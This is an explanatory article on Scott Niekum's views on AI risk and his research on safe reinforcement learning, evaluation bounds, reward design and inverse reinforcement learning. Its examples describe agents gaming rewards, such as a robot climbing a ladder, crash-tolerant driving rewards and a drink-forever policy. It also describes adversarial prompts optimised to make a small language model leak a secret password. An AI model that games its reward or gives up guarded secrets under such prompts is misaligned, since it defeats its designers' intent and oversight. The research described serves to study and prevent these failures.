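# Scott Niekum on safe imitation learning, reward learning and reward design

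## Niekum's career and his stated views on AI risk

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist who works on robot learning and on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. He is a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR). His research grew out of wanting people who cannot program to be able to teach a robot a household job by showing it. A robot that has watched someone a few times still has to guess what that person wanted, and much of his later work concerns how to make that guess and how far to trust it. He has done nearly all of this research with students and colleagues.

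Niekum earned his first degree at Carnegie Mellon University. Hodges (2017), in *New Faculty Profile*, traces his interest in AI to reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* on hour-long bus rides to an internship. In 2013 he finished a doctorate at UMass Amherst under Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. After two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he joined the University of Texas at Austin in 2015 and returned to Amherst as an associate professor in September 2022, according to his online CV. He has since become a full professor. He also lists himself on his UMass Amherst page as an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics, part of a program for academics who keep their university posts.

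### The robot and the ladder

In 2023, NPR, the American public radio network, asked Niekum whether unregulated AI would mean the end of civilisation. In KPBS's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, he answered with the example of a robot learning to jump. The trainer rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground, so the robot fetches a ladder and climbs it. This meets the stated goal, but the robot may have scratched something on the way or used a ladder the trainer didn't want it to touch.

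Researchers call the payment per inch a *reward function*, a formula that scores each situation or action. The *return* is the sum of those scores over a whole run, often with later rewards discounted: $G=\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to raise its return.

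As an invented example, suppose the robot receives a reward each second equal to its height in inches, with no discounting. Jumping 20 inches every second for a minute yields a total reward of at most 1,200, while standing five feet up a ladder for the same minute yields 3,600. The learning algorithm is working correctly when it favors the ladder, and the fault is in the reward formula.

The trainer could drop the formula and use *imitation learning*, which trains a policy from recorded examples of people jumping. No ladder appears in the recordings, so they don't teach the robot to fetch one. But they also don't teach it to jump higher than the people did, and they give it little guidance in situations those people never faced. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from the recordings the reward function the jumpers seem to be pursuing. This can bring back the original problem, because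 if no ladder was available, "height off the ground" explains every recorded jump, and the robot may infer the same formula that failed.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees pairs of clips and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices, and RL then trains the policy on that reward function. One comparison between a jump and a climb would count heavily against the height formula, provided somebody shows the person that pair. RLHF is no longer just a laboratory technique. In *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, a project with about $600,000 from the US National Science Foundation, Niekum places RLHF at the core of many of the most successful approaches to alignment, in both robotics and language models.

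Niekum asked NPR's listeners to imagine self-driving cars or AI weapons that take instructions just as literally as the robot in the ladder example. The example shows that the goal people state can differ from what they actually want. How much harm this causes depends on what the system can do and what people have put it in charge of, and his public remarks on that point have changed.

### From HAL to the extinction statement

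In April 2017 Niekum gave a banquet speech titled "'But What About Skynet?': Separating Fact from Fiction in Artificial Intelligence". A year later, for the fiftieth anniversary of the film *2001*, he told Robards-Forbes (2018), in *Fifty Years after Sci-Fi’s “2001,” Rethinking Our Relationship with AI*, that every new technology has its doomsayers and that the public misunderstood AI. He said researchers were building algorithms that each addressed one narrow problem, such as controlling a lift. A machine like HAL, the film's murderous computer, could be dangerous only if it were a general intelligence, and in his opinion no AI system was yet as intelligent as an ant. He thought the good questions about AI were "mostly about how humans are going to use AI", and much less about AI doing something dangerous on its own.

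On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Niekum signed it, as did Barto, whom the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the notable signatories. Niekum told NPR that research on AI safety, regulation and ways to reduce harm had fallen behind the huge gains in AI capabilities, and that researchers needed time and money to catch up.

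Niekum's position did change between 2018 and 2023, though perhaps less than it seems. In 2018 he said that AI had to be general to be dangerous. In 2023, KPBS reported, he brought up the lift again, but this time as the simple end of a range that extended to "extremely general agents" such as ChatGPT. If both remarks are right, the main reassurance from 2018 no longer holds. But he had never thought human-level machine intelligence impossible in principle, and he had already compared AI to a bridge, which will also get out of control if engineers design it badly.

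### The case for acting at the design stage

The bridge comparison appears again, as a full argument, in *Scott Niekum*, his entry in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's directory of researchers concerned with existential safety. The entry is undated, but the title and university listed for him show that it is from after September 2022.

Niekum argues that later repairs will probably not fix every alignment failure, safety problem or social harm. He says engineers can best deal with many of these while designing a system, for example by using learning methods that account for risk and models built to support auditing. By the time many harms appear, he writes, it will be too late to change the basic technology or the entrenched habits of the community behind it. He concludes that research on the building blocks has to start now. This conclusion also assumes, though he doesn't say so,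 that researchers can tell today which building blocks future systems will need.

Niekum's argument is open to objection here, because nobody knows what form future systems will take, and engineers often learn what to design against from failures in use. For example, someone who accepted his 2018 description of AI and spent five years building safety into single-purpose controllers would have prepared for the wrong kind of system. Late fixes have also worked better than one might expect from his argument. Developers apply RLHF to a language model after most of its training is over, and much of alignment has since relied on it.

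But RLHF also supports Niekum's side. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games before anyone used it on a chatbot, so at least some early work remains useful when the technology changes. RLHF also shows how practices become entrenched. It was already routine by the time of a 2024 workshop that Niekum helped to organise. In the workshop's announcement, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues complain that current approaches mostly rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means, and that the alignment literature has mostly neglected these assumptions. Niekum's opening claim is also modest, since he says only that repairs will not fix *everything*. His argument makes a good case for some early design work, especially work that does not depend on one kind of system, but it leaves open how researchers should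 divide their effort between design and repair.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics of the 2023 statement worry less about its truth than about its effect on public attention. MIT News wrote that June that speculation about where AI is heading matters but can drown out discussion of how to handle the AI already in use. AI Now Institute (2025), a policy research group critical of the industry, argues more harshly that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of what a person can, gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems already affect their citizens. The institute is criticizing talk of AGI rather than of extinction, but talk of extinction would give governments the same excuse. Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist, criticizes the motives behind such talk. She told the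 *New Yorker*, in a remark that *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) repeats, that the same people alternate between selling utopia and doom, with money from the billionaires who build the systems.

Asked in his NPR interview which harms AI had already done, Niekum said that many fall more heavily on minorities. He cited facial recognition, which works less well on Black people and has led to false arrests. He also named misinformation. "It's a spectrum", he said in the KPBS text, and he expected both the kinds of risk and their severity to grow as AI became more capable. He discussed related issues in the media over the following months. In August 2023 he joined a panel on Boston's WBUR about AI, art and racial bias. *Wired* then quoted him in an article on how AI development had sped up in the six months after Elon Musk called for a pause, and in January 2024 he joined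 a BBC World Service discussion of whether AI will erode people's rights.

So Niekum does not ignore present harms. But he is only one signatory, and his concern does not settle whether the statement he signed drew the attention of newspapers and legislatures away from those harms. The harms at the two ends of his spectrum also do not always share a cause. A false arrest after a bad face match has more to do with skewed data and careless police work than with a robot that takes its reward literally. The methods for addressing them overlap somewhat, though. In 2022, Giguere, Niekum and colleagues published work on guaranteeing that a model stays fair when the make-up of the population changes.

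Gebru's point about money does not fit Niekum well. Most of the grants he lists up to 2024 came from the National Science Foundation and the US armed services, and the one from Amazon was a shared award of $55,000. His current role at Amazon Robotics ties him more closely to industry.

### How the work came to be called alignment

At Texas, Niekum ran the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab, and in UT Computer Science's *Scott Niekum* he gave his goal as robots that could work in homes and workplaces with little help from experts. His talks from those years were about safety. He gave "Efficient and Safe Learning from Demonstration" in November 2017 and "Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics" eleven times between November 2018 and January 2021. His talk titles began to mention alignment in July 2021, with "Quantifying Risk and Value Alignment of Policies". He then gave "The Role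 of Guarantees in Value Alignment" twice in 2022 and "Models of Human Preference for AI Alignment" in July 2023.

The slides for the much-repeated talk, in a version from about 2021, show how one subject led to the other. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, proposes that safety equals correctness plus confidence. Correctness means meeting or exceeding some measure of performance. Confidence means a guarantee, usually a probabilistic one, of correctness. If $\rho(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $\rho_{\min}$ is the least that its users will accept, one can write the definition as

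$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi)\ge\rho_{\min}\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the data the engineers happen to collect. With $\delta=0.05$, such a test passes an unacceptable policy at most one time in twenty.

Such guarantees have different requirements. Formal verification can prove that a car will never crash, but only if the model of the world it uses is perfect. Shielding, which blocks any action that could break a stated rule, is in the same strict category. Statistical bounds don't require a perfect model, but they need a great deal of data. Approximate methods are less demanding but guarantee nothing.

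The definition's weakness is that it takes the measure of performance as given. If the robot is scored by height, the one on the ladder is correct and, after enough trials, confidently correct. The second half of the talk therefore drops the assumption that the reward function has been written down. On this reading, alignment is the same safety problem without a given measure of performance. The task, which Niekum calls "Value Aligned Imitation Learning", is to bound, without knowing the true reward, how much worse the robot does than the person it learned from.

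His teaching changed in the same direction. The graduate course CS 690S was "Human-Centric Machine Learning" in spring 2024 and "AI Alignment" in spring 2026. A decade earlier, his course at Texas was "Robot Learning". In *CS 690S*, Niekum (2026) tells students that alignment matters more as AI systems grow more capable and people deploy them more often, and he declines to adopt any one definition of the term. The early weeks covered imitation, reward hacking (scoring well on a reward function in ways its designer did not want) and IRL. In April the class turned to AI risks, red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and deception.

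### Early robot work and other kinds of human signal

Niekum was interested in reward functions from the start. In 2010 he, Barto and Lee Spector used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, to search for reward functions that help an agent learn. The following year he and Barto published a method for an agent to discover reusable skills by grouping similar pieces of its experience. With Osentoski, Konidaris and Barto, he developed methods that cut a recording of a task into component movements without anyone marking where each movement begins and ends. Later work with Atkeson, Jain and others gave robots models of articulated objects such as doors and drawers, whose parts can move only in certain ways.

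Other projects draw on signals people give without operating a robot. Saran and colleagues (2021) used records of where a person looks to guide imitation learning. EMPATHIC, by Cui and colleagues (2020), treats the facial reactions of someone watching an agent as evidence of how well the agent is doing. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) gave an agent extra reward for behaviour that fits a written instruction. RL Zero, by Sikchi and colleagues (2024), needs no reward function for the new task. A video model generates a clip of the behaviour that a sentence describes, and the method matches the clip's frames to the agent's past observations, which the agent then imitates.

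## Safety when people write the objective themselves

Some safety rules are easy to state exactly. A water tank must not overflow, and a car must not hit a wall. An agent that learns by trial and error may break such rules many times before it learns to keep them, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem, Niekum and three colleagues (2017) put a *shield* between the agent and the world to enforce the rules from the start.

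### How a shield works

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody has written down how, so an agent has to learn when to open the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. After each switch, the valve must also keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

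The engineers begin by writing these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". The overflow rule is $G(\text{level}<100)$. One half of the valve rule is

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big),$$

which requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. The method handles only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where any violation occurs at a definite moment. "The car eventually arrives" is not such a rule.

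Next they write a coarse model of the environment. For the tank, this model includes the flow limits but not the heater. The model must allow for everything that can happen in the environment, though it may also allow for things that never happen.

An algorithm then combines the rules and the model into a game. On each turn, an imaginary opponent picks any water level the model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The game for the tank has 602 states. Solving the game yields the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the opponent does. In game state $g$, with observation $l$, the shield permits action $a$ only if the next state, $\delta(g,l,a)$, lies in $W$.

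The result for the tank can be checked by hand. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow, so the level could rise by 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both thresholds follow from the rules and the flow limits, without an engineer specifying them. The paper also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

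A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions at each step, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent is still training, the trainer can either penalize the blocked action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

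The team tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, and the agent scored about as well as it did without it.

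These tests favoured the method. In the grid worlds, the model of the environment was exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and passengers directly from the simulator. The safety guarantee depends on such knowledge. If the tank's pipe can in fact deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres may take the level to 102. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the guarantee doesn't cover such behaviour. The paper calls the need for a model the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

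Shielding is still an active field. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite the original paper. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is about guarantees that hold with a stated probability (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of an RL task).

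### Judging a new policy from old data

A shield doesn't measure how well a policy performs within the rules. Someone replacing a factory robot's controller would like to know how well the new one performs before switching it on, but often has only recordings of the old one. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates a new policy's return from another policy's data.

The basic tool is *importance sampling*, which gives a recorded run more weight if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it. With $n$ runs from the old policy $\pi_b$, the estimate for the new policy $\pi_e$ is

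$$\hat V(\pi_e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i,\qquad \rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid S_t)},$$

where $G_i$ is the return of run $i$, and $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$. The environment responds to a given action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel and the engineer doesn't need to know them. The estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

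An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a particular set of recordings, as an invented example shows. Suppose each step offers two actions, A and B. The old policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses A with probability 0.9. Each A then multiplies a run's weight by $0.9/0.5=1.8$, and each B multiplies it by 0.2. A run of twenty As gets a weight of $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000. The new policy would produce that run 12% of the time, but the old one produces it about once in a million runs. An engineer with 1,000 recordings will almost certainly have no such run, so the estimate will leave out the new policy's most common run. If the recordings do include one, it adds about 127 times its return to the average and dominates the other 999.

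For this reason researchers want a *high-confidence lower bound* as well as an estimate: a number $V_\delta$, computed from the data, with

$$\Pr\big(V_\delta\le V(\pi_e)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

As in the definition of safety from Niekum's slides, $\delta$ is the maximum allowed chance, such as 5%, that unlucky data mislead the engineer. A policy passes if the bound is above the lowest return its users will accept. Even an extremely low bound satisfies the formula, so the practical question is how much data it takes to get a bound high enough to be useful.

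Exact bounds usually take more data than a robot can supply, so Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, used approximate ones. Bootstrapping draws many new data sets from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, makes an estimate from each, and takes as the bound the value that 5% of the estimates fall below. One of their two methods learns a model of the environment from each resampled set and runs the new policy inside it. The other uses a learned model only to reduce the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. On two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and steering between cliffs, both methods generally came close to the true value with less data than earlier methods.

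These bounds can be wrong more than 5% of the time, and the paper calls them "semi-safe". If the learned model is of the wrong kind, more data may not help the method that relies on it fully. In the cliff task, a wrong model gave a bound that stayed too low, which is wasteful, but a bound that stayed too high would be dangerous. The paper recommends the exact methods when safety must be strict and there is enough data to use them.

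A bound on the average return can also hide rare disasters. A treatment policy that helps most patients and badly harms one in fifty may have an excellent average. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns instead, by adding up the weights of the runs whose return is at most $\nu$:

$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le\nu\}.$$

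This curve gives the median, the variance and the average of the worst 5% of runs. The method also puts a band around the curve that contains the true curve with a chosen probability, so bounds on all these quantities hold at once. But it doesn't fix the problem with the weights, so the variance of its estimates still grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### Training a model so that it is easier to audit

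The methods above take the policy as given and leave the evaluator to cope. Niekum's argument for acting at the design stage suggests changing the policy as well. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to earn a high return and to be easy to predict:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb E_s\Big[\big(V_\pi(s)-\hat V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average return, $V_\pi(s)$ is its true return from starting situation $s$, $\hat V(s)$ is an evaluator's estimate of that return, and $\beta$ is the weight on accurate evaluation. The evaluator uses results from a few short test scenarios, five in the main experiments, to predict the policy's return from other starting situations.

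The paper proves that if the evaluator never changes, raising $\beta$ can only lower the return or leave it unchanged. The agent can then reduce the error only by moving towards behaviour the evaluator already predicts well. The method therefore trains the evaluator alongside the agent, which avoids most of the loss in return. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the average error was 13.9, against 35.3 for the best standard method applied to an ordinarily trained policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, it was 4.2 against 5.3, and on the four-legged Ant it was slightly worse, at 16.5 against 15.8. Returns matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary training. But these are average errors, and the method provides no confidence bound. In these three tests, the examination also took place in the same simulated world as the real task. In a small navigation task where the two worlds differed, the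 error was still lower than with the standard methods, but by a narrower margin.

Average return is the wrong quantity to predict when the worry is a failure that happens once in ten thousand uses. Tests before release cover far fewer cases than the public will later supply, and may contain no serious failure at all. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting such failures from the near misses. They give every test case a risk score, take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test cases scored at least as high as each. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share,

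$$\log S(\tau)\approx a\tau+b,$$

where $S(\tau)$ is the share of cases scoring above $\tau$. Extending the line to a share of $1/n$ gives the forecast for $n$ uses, $\hat Q(n)=-(\log n+b)/a$. Suppose, for instance, that one case in 1,000 scores 5 or more, and that each extra point makes a case ten times rarer. The forecast for 100,000 uses is then a score of 7.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out when the forecast goes wrong. It is usually too high, which is the safer error, but it can be too low if high scores thin out more slowly than the line predicts. They are most concerned about a rare, severe kind of failure that is missing from the test set but occurs in use, since ten mild failures carry no information about it.

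Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is an extra training term, the *forecastability loss*. The procedure repeatedly splits a pool of cases at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and penalises the squared errors. Used alone, this loss often made models more predictable by making them worse, because forecasts tend to be too high. So they discard any training signal that would raise the risk of a case, and add a term to preserve the model's ordinary performance.

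One of their two experiments is a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, holds a secret password and is instructed never to reveal it. Most prompts are moderate attempts to extract the password, and a rare few contain text that an algorithm optimised to extract it. On passwords that were not used in training, the new loss cut the chance of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude. Direct training against leaks did equally well, but it disturbed the model's answers to ordinary prompts more than a hundred times as much. The new loss also cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast about sixtyfold. Direct training, a simple correction applied to the forecast afterwards, and the two combined each cut it less than twentyfold.

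The other experiment is an 8-by-8 gridworld where an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. About 0.15% of layouts are full of traps, so most test sets contain none, while the deployment set contains three on average. The risk score is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible on that layout. The new loss cut the worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training, and it also raised the average return. It improved the forecasts by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from direct training. After the simple correction, the new loss improved them more, by a factor of 52 compared with 26.

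Both experiments are small, and the researchers built the rare danger into them. The training pools came from the same mixture of cases as the final test, so the models were trained on the kind of failure that the forecast would otherwise miss. The forecast could presumably still miss a danger that nobody thought to put in the pool.

### When the written reward is wrong

Niekum's definition of safety takes the measure of performance as given, and all these methods share that weakness. A shield enforces the rule someone specified, off-policy evaluation estimates the return under the reward function someone wrote, and the forecasts extrapolate a risk score someone chose.

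Published reward functions give reason to worry. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used RL to train self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. W. Bradley Knox, Alessandro Allievi, Holger Banzhaf, Felix Schmitt and Peter Stone, from Bosch, the University of Texas and Sony AI, wrote the paper. Niekum was not an author, but Knox, Allievi and Stone later worked with him on a study that the paper had called for.

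They devised eight simple checks for reward functions. Four detect faults: the reward mixes hints about how to drive with the outcomes people want, ranks two trips differently from the way people would, allows more risk than people would accept, or leaves a loophole that trained agents exploit. The other four look for warning signs: a missing goal, one outcome counted twice, tuning by trial and error, or an incomplete description of the task.

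One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to work out both scores, and in seven the crash scored higher. For the other two, the team asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. The answer is the probability $p$ of a successful trip at which

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

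In an invented example where parking scores 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −100, $p$ is one half, so a car that crashes on just under half its trips still scores better by driving than by parking. For driving to score better only when the car crashes less than once in a million trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 100 million. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scores better than parking until the car crashes 2,000 times as often as the team estimates a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old does.

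Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties mild, since an agent that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. The final reward then reflects what people want.

Knox and colleagues also asked the teams behind these papers how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that answered had tuned them by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car behaved as they wanted. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how this practice affects a reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox, Niekum and colleagues, provided some.

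Thirty people with RL experience, mostly doctoral students but including seven advanced undergraduates, each had an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty. It became thirsty at random, and the water was in a different corner from the food. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One simple solution was to give one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise.

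Even so, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the intended one for at least some placements of the food and water. 83% of the submissions worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant set the values by asking how good each state was: 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry and −1 for both. Although each value looks sensible, the agent's best policy is to drink forever, because it can stand at the water and collect 0.3 at every step while hungry, up to 60 points in a run, whereas it loses a point for every step it takes hungry and thirsty. Of the 30 participants, 83% reasoned state by state in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

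Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess, 15 of 22, had *overfit* their reward function, tuning it to one learning set-up at the expense of others. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward function the person had discarded did much better than the final one with any of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the 53% figure because they promised a bonus for the best results using an algorithm of the participant's choice, which gave people little reason to make their reward functions work with other algorithms.

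The paper's computer experiments give stronger evidence of overfitting. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same task by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing only the discount factor, $\gamma$, from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. The team suggests writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the agent learn, so that tuning the second doesn't change the first. All of this evidence comes from one toy task, but a reward should be easy to get right in a task that simple.

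Checks of this kind catch gross errors. Knox and colleagues had found no way to measure how far a reward function departs from what the people affected want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares how a reward function ranks patterns of behaviour with how a person ranks them. According to the paper, the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they really believe.

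## Inferring the objective from demonstrations, with a bound on the error

If people can't reliably write a reward function, a robot can try to infer one from watching them do the task. But more than one reward function always fits the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. And a recording of someone walking round a puddle shows that puddles are worse than pavement, but not how much worse. A robot needs that information to choose a route if it starts somewhere the short route crosses the puddle.

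One can still ask how badly a learned policy might do, given all the reward functions that fit the recordings. The measure is *policy loss*,

$$L(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R,$$

where $V^{\pi}_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, and $V^*_R$ is the best return any policy could earn under it. Off-policy evaluation can't supply this number, because it needs recordings that include the rewards.

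### From plausible reward functions to a bound

Daniel Brown, then Niekum's doctoral student at Texas, worked on this problem with him for several years. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) bounds the policy loss using only demonstrations and a way to solve the task for any given reward function.

They start from Bayesian IRL, a method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where a feature might record the type of terrain or whether a car is in a collision. Brown and Niekum make the sizes of the weights add up to 1, so that nobody can inflate or shrink the loss by rescaling the reward. The method also assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often:

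$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $c$ sets how much to trust the demonstrator, from 0 for someone who acts at random to very large values for an expert. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations.

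The posterior is too complicated to write out, so the algorithm samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through possible weights that spends more time where the posterior is higher. For each sampled reward function $R_i$, the algorithm computes the policy loss $Z_i=L(\pi,R_i)$, then sorts the losses. The 95% *value at risk* is the loss that only 5% of the posterior exceeds. The 95th percentile of the sample estimates it, but that estimate may be too low by chance. The algorithm therefore uses a loss further up the sorted list, high enough that it is unlikely to fall below the true value.

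With 59 independent samples, the method must use the largest loss as its bound. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk, so the chance that all 59 do is $0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$. The largest loss is therefore an upper bound on the 95% value at risk with just over 95% confidence. With more samples, the method can use a loss below the largest. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps of MCMC, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which left about 495 samples. Their formula then picks the 478th smallest loss. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. Even if the value at risk were calculated exactly, there would still be a 5% chance, according to the posterior, that the true loss is higher.

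Earlier bounds had to hold for the worst possible reward function, no matter how unlikely the demonstrations made it. Brown and Niekum compared their bound with Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. After one demonstration, the new bound averaged 0.94 and the old one 142.59. The old bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The new bound was at or above the true loss in 98% of trials. The test conditions favored it, though, because the simulated demonstrator was optimal, which matched the method's settings, and the true reward weights came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior.

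The driving test shows how a worst-case bound can be too pessimistic. The agent drives faster than the traffic on a three-lane road, and the method was given one 100-step demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random and hit nobody. Brown and Niekum then scored three policies. A safe policy that preferred the right lane had no collisions, one that ignored other cars averaged 13.65 collisions, and one that aimed at them averaged 42.75. The new method ranked them correctly, with loss bounds of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A worst-case bound, which puts all the weight on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration, ranked the safe policy last. Collisions are rare compared with time spent in a lane, so by this measure keeping right differed more from the demonstration than crashing did.

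The main drawback is that every step of the random walk requires solving the task again under a new reward function, which is quick on a small grid but far too slow for a video game.

When the bound is too high, a robot can ask for help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Brown, Yuchen Cui and Niekum, chooses the questions that should most reduce the value at risk. Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) has the robot show its own attempts, which a person divides into good and bad parts. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the bound to let a robot judge when it has seen enough demonstrations.

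### Learning from ranked demonstrations

IRL usually looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, which is a poor assumption about someone steering a robot arm for the first time. Such a person may still be able to tell a better attempt from a worse one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on that ability. It takes recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ to give the better ones a higher total. The probability that recording $j$ ranks above recording $i$ follows a logistic model,

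$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}},\qquad \hat J(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r_\theta(s),$$

and training minimises $-\sum\log P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)$ over the ranked pairs. If the network predicts totals of 5 and 3, for instance, the model gives the first recording an 88% chance of being the better one.

Suppose someone ranks three recorded jumps of 10, 15 and 20 inches. A robot that imitates the best of them jumps 20 inches. A reward function that explains the ranking gives more reward for more height, so it rates a 25-inch jump above all three recordings, and RL can search for one. T-REX can surpass its teacher this way, but rewarding height could also send the robot back up the ladder.

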